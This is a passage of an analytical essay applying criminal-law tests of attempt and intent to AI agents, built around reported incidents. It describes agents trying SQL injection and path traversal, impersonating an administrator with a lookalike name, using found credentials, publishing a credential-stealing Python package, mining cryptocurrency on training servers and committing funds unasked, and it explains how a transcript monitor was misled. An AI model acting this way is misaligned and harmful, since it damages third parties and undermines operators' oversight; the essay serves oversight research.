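An agent goes further when it tests a boundary by trying something the system should refuse. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports many examples from the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly. When that failed, it tried a service that turns web pages into text, and then it packed a small program of its own into a web address. In May and June, agents with similar tasks tried to hack three public data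 providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They saw only a small number of probes and no evidence that any had worked, though their records were incomplete.

Some of these boundary tests are stronger evidence than others. People and agents often request a page that turns out to be closed, and trying another route is a normal response to a broken link. At the New Mexico library, however, the agents tried SQL injection, which is sending text that the site's database will run as a command. They also tried path traversal, which is altering an address to request files outside the public folder. These techniques work only if the site has a flaw, and nobody needs them for an ordinary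 library search. Unless an operator has asked for a security test, their use is good evidence that an agent is trying to get past the site's controls, but not that it is looking for anything secret. The agents at the library were apparently still looking for the data their task required.

Milder tests are much more common. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe two crude, failed hacking attempts, on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada. They also found a much wider range of aggressive tactics that fell short of hacking, in which agents used government sites in unintended ways, sometimes against the sites' explicit policies. This behavior was not limited to OpenAI's agents. *Incident Investigations*, a collection from Transluce, the research group that published both studies, includes a volunteer's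 report that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around EPA registration and bot checks during benchmark runs.

Trying someone else's credential is more serious. An agent can come across a password by accident while reading public code, but it has to take a further step to log in with it. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the security company Asymmetric found agents had accessed data from 55 websites, most of it public. The agents had also looked for exposed configuration files, which often contain passwords. According to Cybersecurity Dive, before the Hugging Face breach an agent found credentials on the open internet and shared them with other agents, and one later used them. Even logging in may have an innocent explanation, because companies often leave keys in project files for their agents to use.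 A reviewer can usually check whether the operator meant the agent to have that key.

Finally, an agent may get into the system, which is the closest match to the Code's example of unlawfully entering a building. Some harm may already have occurred by this stage. But even entry can result from assigned work. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it gave a simulated company what it thought was an invented name. The name matched a real internet domain, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site, in some cases reaching a production database.

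Impersonation can accompany any of these acts, and it is often more informative to a reviewer than the probing. An agent that poses as a member of staff claims more authority or trust than it has. Few ordinary tasks call for that, although a company may ask for a test of whether its employees fall for fake messages. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes a report of OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki. They created an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Such a careful imitation is clearly deceptive and hard to explain as a slip, but according to the report, the agents' reasons are unknown.

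### How strongly an act corroborates a purpose

The Model Penal Code does not specify how strong "strongly corroborative" has to be. A likelihood ratio can make the phrase more precise by comparing how often an act occurs with the purpose and without it. If agents with a harmful aim probe nine times as often as agents without one, probing has a likelihood ratio of 9. An act that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not corroborate the purpose.

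The ratio has to be combined with the base rate, which is how common harmful aims are. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 has a harmful aim. Suppose also that probing occurs in 90% of harmful runs and 10% of ordinary ones, while a rarer act, such as logging in with a stolen password, occurs in 50% of harmful runs and 0.01% of ordinary ones. These numbers are invented. In 100,000 runs, they would give the following results.

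| Act | Harmful runs with the act | Ordinary runs with the act | Chance that a flagged run is harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probing | 90 of 100 | 9,990 of 99,900 | About 0.9% |
| The rarer act | 50 of 100 | About 10 of 99,900 | About 83% |

A monitor that looks for probing catches nearly all the harmful runs, but more than 99% of the runs it flags are ordinary. The rarer act has a likelihood ratio of 5,000, so a run flagged for it is usually harmful, but a monitor that looks only for that act misses half of the harmful runs. An overseer could reasonably use both monitors, responding mildly to probing and more strongly to the rarer act.

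The real base rate of harmful aims may be even lower than in the invented example. Irregular found incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If harmful aims were that rare in the example, the figure for the rarer act would fall from 83% to about 33%. Irregular also reports that existing monitoring tools flag most attacks that models make legitimately as part of a test.

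Anthropic faced the same problem on a much larger scale after its Claude models got into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew about, and no others of similar or worse severity. With more than two million flagged transcripts for each incident, it would have been absurd to treat each flag as an accusation, but the scan was useful for deciding what to read next.

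A likelihood ratio also depends on the agent's task. Agents that repair networks routinely test connections, but an agent writing a sales report rarely has a reason to. If probing occurred in 90% of harmful report-writing runs and only 0.1% of ordinary ones, rather than 10%, its ratio would be 900 instead of 9. A reviewer should therefore compare an agent with others doing the same kind of work.

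Other evidence changes the starting probability. If an agent's reasoning trace has already made a harmful aim as likely as not, probing with a likelihood ratio of only 9 would raise the probability from 50% to 90%, provided that the ratio still holds among agents with similar traces. It often won't hold exactly, because signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons. An agent that cannot find a file may write about getting around the restriction, test the boundary and look for another login, all because of the same broken link. Counting these as three independent signs would make the case against the agent look much stronger than it is.

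### Responding to a probe

When most flagged runs are ordinary, an overseer's response to probing should do little harm even if it is mistaken many times a day. Logging the probe takes almost no effort and preserves the evidence in case something worse follows. The overseer can also ask the agent or its operator why the task needs that database and, if neither has a good answer, remove the agent's access to it.

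Narrowing the permissions also makes later conduct easier to interpret. An agent that tests a database before any clear refusal may not know whether it is allowed in. If it is refused and then tries an injection or another employee's password, it is much less likely to be acting out of ignorance. These acts are also rarer in ordinary work, so their likelihood ratio is higher.

Probing should count as part of an attempt only if a reviewer can point to an act outside the agent's scope, directed at a particular protected system, that agents on the same task seldom perform. The reviewer should also have evidence of what the agent was trying to obtain or change. Using a tailored exploit or a borrowed password could be such an act, and the agent's trace, messages or choice of files could be evidence of its aim. The agent need not have gained access, because requiring that would repeat the weakness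 of the last-act test.

The agent in the company's network that tested which databases its login would open falls short of this standard. Its tests justify a log entry and perhaps a question, whether or not it has also drafted a plan to copy the customer records. Such a plan would be a reason to pause it. If the agent then tried an administrator's password on the customer database without permission, an overseer could fairly call that an attempt to get in. With the plan as evidence of its aim, there would also be a good case under the substantial-step test for calling it an attempt to take the records, though an English court might still regard it as preparation for copying them.

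The agents on Epoch AI's website went beyond checking their own permissions and tried exploits and impersonated staff. Together, these acts would be strong evidence of attempted unauthorised access if the agents' assigned task had nothing to do with breaking into websites. If the evaluation had told them to attack a site they believed was a simulation, the same acts would mainly show that they were following instructions. The exploits alone would not establish an attempt to steal private data in either case, because an agent may try to get past a website's defences to reach something that was publicly available.

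## Acquiring resources: the malicious Python package

Unlike an agent that sends an exploit, one that gathers accounts, money or computing power may still be far from any target. Nearly everything it gathers also has ordinary uses. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took hundreds of actions looking for an email address, a phone number and money so that it could publish a malicious Python package. Anthropic released the transcript with the actions numbered, so readers can look for the point at which the model had done enough for an attempt.

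### From a practice target to the public internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the incident on 30 July, and the company published a longer assessment in September. The agent was working on a capture-the-flag exercise against a made-up company, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions did not limit where the agent could look for the information.

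At action 30, the agent reached the real internet with credentials it had found in the exercise. It also read a document saying that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a particular Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Between actions 60 and 69, the agent decided to publish a package under that name, with hidden code to collect login credentials from the computer that installed it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible that they did.

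The agent needed a PyPI account to publish anything, and an email address to register the account. It tried many email providers between actions 85 and 300, but it needed a phone number to get an address. From about action 300 to action 560, it looked for a free phone number and then for money to pay for one. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency, without success. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called this a "comically convoluted sequence of steps". Eventually the agent found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and used it to register a PyPI account.

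The agent published its package between actions 1395 and 1450, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them between actions 1456 and 1560 to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. The agent began working on a second malicious package at action 1685 and was still preparing it when the session timed out at action 1881.

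### The stages under each test

The tests of attempt require a purpose, so this analysis first assumes that the agent knew it was on the real internet and meant to run its code on other people's computers and take their credentials. That assumption needs to be examined afterwards, because the agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

The one test in the table not yet described is the probable-desistance test. *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Roy Mandujano, Defendant-appellant* (Rives, 1974), the appeal court's opinion in the San Antonio heroin case, lists it. Under this test, conduct is an attempt if it will lead to the crime in the ordinary course of events unless somebody else interrupts it.

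| Test | Reaches the internet (30) | Settles on the package (60–69) | Tries email providers (85–300) | Seeks a phone number and money (300–560) | Publishes the package (1395–1450) | Uses a stolen credential (1456–1560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last act | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indispensable element | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| German rule | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
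| Dangerous proximity | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| English "more than merely preparatory" | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Unequivocality | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probable desistance | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Abnormal step | No | No | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial step | No | No | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Nothing the agent had done by action 30 would count as an attempt under any of the tests, because it had not yet thought of the package. When it settled on the package, it had a plan but had not yet acted on it.

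Publishing the package would be at least an attempt under all of the tests, because the agent then had nothing left to do except wait for somebody to install it. If PyPI had removed the package before anyone installed it, this would have been a complete attempt. But 15 systems installed it, so the agent would have completed the crime, given the assumed purpose. Logging in to the security company's database was another completed crime.

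The tests give different results for the long middle part of the run. At action 560 the agent had no usable email address, no PyPI account and no published package, and it was more than 800 actions away from publishing. Under the indispensable-element test, the missing account means there was no attempt yet. A court applying the dangerous-proximity test might find an attempt a little earlier than usual, since malicious software can spread to many strangers, but the agent was still a long way from success. An English court would probably compare the agent with Geddes, the man found in a school with rope and tape. He had equipped himself but had not started, while the agent had not yet managed to equip itself.

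The unequivocality test also identifies an attempt only at a late stage. Someone watching the agent's actions without access to its reasoning would have seen it filling in registration forms. Its efforts to pay for a phone number looked more suspicious, but they suggested payment fraud at least as much as malicious software.

The abnormal-step test places the start of the attempt earlier, at the point where an ordinary person would have stopped. Many people open throwaway email accounts, but very few would look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number to open one. Anthropic made a similar observation in July, writing that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths the agent went to that this was no longer just an exercise.

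Probable desistance is hard to judge in a human case because a court can only guess whether the defendant would have continued. With an agent, researchers can partly check by resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded run. Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 67, where the agent committed itself to the package, and it went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of the re-runs. But a single turn is weak evidence of how many of those copies would have continued through hundreds of failed registrations, and a court might doubt that an agent with no email address was likely to succeed.

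The agent had not published the second package when the session ended, so under the last-act test there was no second attempt. But it had already published one malicious package, and making another is much closer than opening an email account to the Model Penal Code's examples of possible substantial steps, which include possessing materials made specially for the crime. A court using the substantial-step test could probably find a second attempt from the unfinished package alone if it already contained the malicious code. For the first attempt, the court would have to explain why a search for a phone number counted.

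### Ordinary resources and a particular plan

In its later investigation, Anthropic took the transcript up to action 81, inserted questions and recorded Mythos 5's answers. Asked why it was going ahead if its target might be real, the model replied that the step it was taking, registering a throwaway account, was not itself the harmful act, and that it would abort if it met what looked like genuine identity checks. The original agent had responded to the demand for a phone number by searching for one, but it did not break a promise, because the model gave this answer only in the re-run. The first part of the answer is the same defence that Mandujano raised when he argued that he had only been preparing.

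The defence is partly right. An email account harms nobody, and an overseer who found one in an agent's records would learn almost nothing from it. The account matters because of what the agent had decided to do with it. Rives quotes an earlier appeal decision, United States v. Noreikis, for the point that obtaining the instrument of a crime may be preparation in one situation and more than preparation in another. The defendants in Noreikis had the chemicals needed to make the drug DMT, and the court held that they had attempted to manufacture it. An email account is more like one common chemical than the whole set, because it has thousands of other uses.

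The Code's list includes materials that can serve "no lawful purpose of the actor under the circumstances", even if they are not made for crime. A Tennessee case, State v. Reeves, shows how circumstances can leave an ordinary object with no lawful use. A twelve-year-old girl told a friend that she meant to poison her teacher's coffee. According to the court's opinion, the teacher came into her classroom the next day and saw Reeves and another girl leaning over her desk. They giggled and ran back to their seats, leaving a purse beside the coffee cup. The purse contained rat poison, and both girls gave written statements about the plan. A jury found that they had attempted second-degree murder.

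Under the rule from Reeves, as quoted in a later Tennessee Supreme Court dissent, a jury is "entitled, but not required" to find a substantial step when someone has materials for a crime at or near the scene and the materials can serve no lawful purpose there. Rat poison is normal in a barn, but it has no innocent use beside a teacher's coffee cup, in the purse of a girl who has said she wants to poison the teacher.

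The rule depends on nearness to the scene, and an email account has no meaningful location. For an agent, the best substitute is probably how specific a resource is to the plan. Money is useful for almost any plan, and an email address is useful for many, including most lawful ones. An address from one of the few disposable services that PyPI accepts, obtained after the agent has decided to publish malicious code there, is much more specific. A package that has the exact name the target will install and contains code to steal credentials has almost no other use. The more specific the resource, the less often an agent without the plan would acquire it, so the likelihood ratio rises and the acquisition corroborates the purpose more strongly.

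Money can also become specific when it belongs to a particular transaction, as Mandujano's $650 did. Rives held that the prosecution did not have to prove that Mandujano's supplier existed. Similarly, the agent's failure to find money or a phone number would not rule out an attempt, because the search could be strong enough evidence of its purpose even if the agent found nothing.

Rives's definition of a substantial step differs slightly from the Code's. He asks whether the conduct strongly corroborates the *firmness* of the defendant's intent, so persistence counts for a great deal. A single failed registration would suggest that the agent was exploring an idea, but from action 85 to action 560 it worked through a series of obstacles to getting the same account. That makes it very unlikely that it was only toying with the plan. Courts that follow the Sixth Circuit might still hesitate to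 find a substantial step, because the agent did not yet have the means to act. The Tenth Circuit's more lenient approach to remaining steps fits the agent's conduct better. Persistence shows that the agent was determined to publish the package, but the agent may still have been wrong about where it was publishing it.

An overseer can use an agent's plan to interpret a resource only if there is some record of the plan. Here the agent wrote its plan in its reasoning trace. If it had written less, the overseer would have seen registrations, failed payments and searches for phone numbers, with nothing to connect them. These would still justify a question, because it is odd for an agent in an offline exercise to need a phone number, but they would not show why the agent wanted one.

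### The ROME agent's mining

Some agents gather resources without any harmful plan that an investigator can identify. The best-known example is ROME, an agent that Alibaba trained to carry out software tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes a burst of security violations that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected from ROME's training servers. They included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation.

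The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the relevant actions itself. It had used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside address, of a kind that can let an outsider get past the firewall.

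The prompts did not call for mining or the outside connection, and the tasks required neither. *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of training an agent by reinforcement learning to use tools on its own. The mining diverted computing power from training and raised the company's costs. The paper does not report the agent's reasoning, the amount it mined or where the money would have gone. It is therefore much stronger evidence that the agent took computing power for an unapproved use than of why it did so.

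The word "instrumental" refers to instrumental convergence, a common argument in AI safety. Whatever its goal, a capable agent can usually achieve more with more money, computing power and access. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to steal customer records could both use a larger budget. Agents with very different goals may therefore gather the same resources, even if nobody told them to.

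This argument supports watching for resource acquisition, but it gives little reason to call such acquisition an attempt. If resources help with almost any goal, acquiring them is weak evidence for any particular goal. An agent planning to steal records and an agent overdoing a harmless task might seek extra computing power about equally often, in which case the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The argument is also about what would be useful to an agent, not what a given agent was doing. ROME's mining does not fit the argument especially well, because the agent used up computing power to produce money that its tasks gave it no way to spend. It may have been repeating something from its training data, or trying actions at random, as models in reinforcement learning do.

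The substantial-step test requires a course of conduct planned to end in a particular crime, and nobody has identified a later crime that ROME's mining would have served. Classifying the mining as preparation would therefore mean guessing what crime it was for and treating that guess as evidence.

An agent with a hidden supply of money and computing power is harder to stop whatever it later does, and by the time its aim becomes clear it may be able to act on it. This justifies intervening early, and one could argue that an overseer should therefore not have to identify the crime. But an overseer can intervene early without claiming to know what the agent was preparing for.

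It makes more sense to treat the mining as a wrong in itself, because the agent took something nobody had granted it. Under criminal law, a person who steals a car to use in a robbery is guilty of stealing the car, whether or not a prosecutor can prove anything about the robbery. The Model Penal Code's offence of theft of services covers someone who knowingly diverts services under their control to their own benefit without being entitled to them. An employee who secretly ran a mining business on the company's servers could fall under it, whatever they planned to do with the money. Whether an agent can do anything "knowingly" is as hard to say here as elsewhere, but a reviewer can establish the taking by comparing what the agent used with what it was allowed to use.

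### A red line for ungranted resources

A workable red line would cover an agent that acquires or uses money, accounts, computing power or access beyond what its operator has granted. A rule against all resource acquisition would make agents useless for much of their work, because they open accounts, rent servers and spend money for their users every day.

Such a rule works only if someone has written down what the agent may use. In the PyPI case, the prompt did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, and Anthropic later wrote that clear limits would probably have kept the agent off the internet. An operator could set a spending limit, list the accounts the agent may open, and cap its computing power. An agent that runs slightly over its limit because a job was larger than expected needs a different response from one that starts an unrelated job. Accounts, servers and connections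 that will outlast the task deserve particular attention, since the agent may still be able to use them after an overseer stops its current work.

In the PyPI run, this red line would have applied much sooner than any of the tests for attempt. The agent had no permission to open outside email accounts, and it began trying to do so about 1,300 actions before it published anything. A rule about access would have applied even sooner, at action 30. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet or probes the boundary of its environment. The answer to every test in the table is "no" at that stage, yet halting the run there would have prevented all the later harm without requiring a finding about the agent's purpose.

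A rule about resources also depends less on what the agent says about itself. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it classified them as permitted on the basis of the agent's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Reading an agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, as OpenAI's sabotage tests found, but it can also mislead one. A monitor can check, without reading the agent's reasons, whether the agent was allowed to open an account.

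The rule is fairly clear for the agent in the company's network that obtained money for a server. If the agent spent from a budget that its operator had approved for renting servers, it did nothing wrong by renting one. If it charged the server to a company card without permission, the operator should freeze the payment and cancel the server, even if the agent only wanted to finish its sales report faster. A written plan to copy the customer records to that server would make the purchase much more serious. The server would then fit the plan as Sawyer's Bitcoin fitted his plan to buy an untraceable rifle, and there would be a reasonable case that the purchase was a substantial step. Under the dangerous-proximity test and in English law, the agent's conduct would probably still be preparation until it began to copy the records.

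## What the agents intended and believed

The comparison of tests in the PyPI case was based on the assumption that Mythos 5 knew it was on the real internet and meant to take credentials from other people's computers. If that assumption is wrong, publishing the package may not have been an attempt, because attempt requires purpose, and purpose depends partly on what the actor believes. For example, a man who shoots at a person he mistakes for a scarecrow is not trying to kill anyone.

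Courts cannot observe a person's purpose directly. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside. They had to judge his intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Jurors can at least assume that a defendant's mind works much like their own, but with an AI agent, somebody first has to decide what it would mean for the agent to have a purpose.

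### Purpose as a reason for acting

Some researchers define purpose by how an agent's choices would change if its situation were different, which avoids any claim about consciousness. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Louis will inherit money if Rufus dies. He would not have planted the bomb if it could make no difference to Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could make no difference to Sibella. By this definition, he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, although he may well be to blame for her death.

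In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a test an observer can run. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 3, and he does not care about the car.

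| What happens | Value to Bob |
|---|---:|
| Bob burns the garage and collects the insurance | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Bob does nothing, and the insurer is certain to pay him anyway | 10 |
| Bob does nothing, and the garage is certain to burn down anyway, with the insurer paying | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Bob does nothing, and Alice's car is certain to be destroyed anyway | 0 |

Bob intended an outcome if doing nothing, with that outcome guaranteed, is worth at least the 7 he gets from starting the fire. Doing nothing is worth 10 with the payment guaranteed and 7 with the burning of the garage guaranteed, so he intended each of these. It is worth 0 with the destruction of the car guaranteed, so he did not intend that. Guaranteeing both the payment and the destruction of the car would also give Bob 10, but the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that makes doing nothing good enough, and the payment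 is enough without the car. When the results of an action are uncertain, the values are averages over what might happen.

The burning garage counts as intended because it is Bob's means of getting the money. English law also treats means as intended. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. This matters for AI agents because developers often say, correctly, that a misbehaving agent was only trying to complete its task. Anthropic says this about all of its incidents. Mythos 5 was trying to solve its exercise, but it chose to do so by stealing credentials, so it also intended the theft, at least as it understood the situation.

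An overseer could run the same test on the agent in the company's network. Suppose it has begun copying customer records to an outside server while writing its sales report. The overseer re-runs it from just before the copying and supplies all the figures the report needs. If the agent no longer copies the records, it was probably copying them for the report. If it still copies them, it probably had some other purpose.

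Ward and colleagues tried this kind of test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that its original answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

The test worked less well on another of their examples. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing a model's situation can reveal its purpose, but can also change what it believes or which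 of its aims prevails.

The two definitions also treat side effects more leniently than criminal law does. Ashton discusses a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft and would be just as happy if the passengers survived. English courts still allow a jury to find that such a person intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent. By Ashton's definition, the bomber has obliquely attempted murder even if the bomb is a dud. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim.

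Under this analysis, most of the harm in the PyPI run would be a side effect. The agent's plan required one user at the fictional company to install the package, and the agent gained nothing from most of the 15 outside systems that installed it. To find oblique intent, a reviewer would have to show that the agent believed it was practically certain that real outsiders would install the package. The agent's direct purpose was to steal the target user's credentials, but it intended to steal from a real person only if it believed that the user was real.

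### Attributing a guilty mind, or doing without one

Lawyers have asked when a court could reasonably treat an AI system as if it had a particular state of mind. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which a person who intends a result keeps looking for ways to make it more likely and adjusts when something goes wrong. An AI system that does the same could count as having that result as its purpose. Mythos 5's long search for an email account fits this description closely.

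Abbott and Sarch suggest that a system knows a fact if it tends to affirm the fact when asked, to act as though it were true, and to change its plans on learning that it is false. Recklessness would require only awareness of a substantial risk. The underlying fault is conduct that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. They compare an AI system to a corporation that learns its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI systems is not justified, because modest changes to the law governing people, and perhaps wider civil liability, would achieve most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

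*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) likewise proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. This approach suits behavioural red lines because an operator can conclude that an agent acted with purpose under a particular rule without deciding whether it has a mind.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid asking what an AI agent intended. They argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and that people might escape liability by using AI if liability depended on intention. They propose objective standards, which in law usually means comparing conduct with what a reasonable actor would have done, regardless of what the actual actor was thinking. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, they add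 that the programs are not themselves the responsible actors.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses an incident that shows the appeal of this approach. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Comparing his instructions with what the agent did shows that it probably exceeded its authority, and stopping the payment doesn't require a theory of machine intent.

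Objective standards are a good basis for pausing an agent or limiting its access, but they cannot establish that it made an attempt. An attempt depends by definition on the purpose of the conduct, so a company that reports one to a regulator still needs evidence of that purpose.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

In July 2026 Anthropic thought it had such evidence and that the evidence favoured the models. The company wrote that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when they rested only on what Claude said it believed. By then its investigators had run several experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript.

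In one, they showed the result of each action in the run, such as the contents of a web page, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results had probably come from real systems. During the run itself, the agent clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

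The agent could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, but it rarely did so while pursuing its plan. The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the agent was busy with its task. Anthropic had also told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access. It was reasonable for the agent to give that statement some weight, but much less reasonable to keep relying on it as contrary evidence accumulated. At action 81 the agent noticed the protection against automated sign-ups on PyPI's registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and would not be okay, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

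Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to the package, nearly 90% of the answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure was about 60% until action 170, then fell to about 15% by action 250. It dropped almost to zero around action 870, when a summary replaced the record of the agent's earlier work, and was still near zero when the agent published the package. After a second summary, around action 1690, it rose to about 30% or 40%.

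This makes the agent's state of mind harder to judge, because intent has to exist when the person acts. When the model adopted the plan, its answers were least consistent with a sincere belief in the simulation. They were most consistent with that belief at publication, hundreds of actions later. The summary may have removed both the model's doubt and the reasons for it.

A further experiment tested whether the agent's stated belief affected its actions. The investigators edited the transcript at action 67, where the agent was about to commit to its plan, to add signs that the system it had reached was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. They then let the model continue for five turns. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed near 45%. (These figures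 are not comparable with the 77% from Anthropic's other re-runs at action 67, which covered only the next turn.) In one re-run the model wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless."

The model's conduct changed only when the investigators inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, and in 22% of the re-runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

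The rise to 88% may overstate the change in the model's beliefs, because it includes re-runs in which the model only hedged. When the investigators asked after such re-runs whether its actions might affect real people or systems, 17% of the answers acknowledged the possibility, compared with 10% without the added signs, and the margins of error overlapped. In many of the re-runs, the model may therefore still have thought a simulation was much more likely. The re-runs show that it was willing to act despite a risk it had noticed, but not that it knew the target was real.

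### Mistake, recklessness and wilful blindness

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that everything it touched was simulated, its best defence would be mistake of fact. Criminal law generally judges an attempt on the facts as the person believed them to be. Ashton describes the English case of Taaffe, who carried cannabis into the country thinking that it was currency and that importing currency was a crime. Importing currency was legal, so he would have committed no offence on the facts as he believed them, and he was not guilty. Similarly, an agent that believes it is publishing a package on a copy of PyPI, for a scripted character to install, is not trying to steal from anyone.

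The defence only partly fits the run. A belief excuses conduct most convincingly when the conduct depends on it, and at action 67 the model changed little about what it did despite strong signs that the system was real. But when it learned for certain that the system was real, it abandoned the original route and looked for a simulated system. It would have had no reason to do either if it had wanted to harm real people, or had not cared at all whether it did. The most natural reading is that it was prepared to go ahead as long as there was some chance that the target was simulated.

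Lawyers would call that recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A small risk can be enough if the possible harm is serious. When investigators asked Mythos 5 at action 81 how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% under further questioning. Even a 5% chance of planting malicious code on strangers' computers is hard to justify just to solve an exercise.

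Recklessness is usually not enough for an attempt, which is why the law has no crime of reckless attempted murder. When no harm has occurred, an attempt differs from ordinary dangerous behaviour mainly in the actor's aim. If the law did not require that aim, every dangerous driver who got home safely would be guilty of an attempted killing.

Some courts make an exception that could matter for agents. They require purpose for the act and its result, but accept recklessness about the surrounding circumstances. In R v Khan (1990), England's Court of Appeal held that a man who intends to have sex and is reckless about whether the woman consents can be guilty of attempted rape. One could argue that Mythos 5 intended to get into a computer and was reckless only about the circumstances, namely whether the computer was real and belonged to somebody else. The argument probably fails for unauthorised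 access, because even the completed crime generally requires the person to know that they lack permission. But a company writing its own red line would have good reason to adopt the rule from Khan. An agent that deliberately breaks into a system without caring much whose it is poses a serious danger, and the company is not deciding whether to send anyone to prison.

A prosecutor might instead try to prove knowledge through wilful blindness. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it, like a smuggler who avoids looking inside the suitcase. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the person must have believed the fact was highly probable and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

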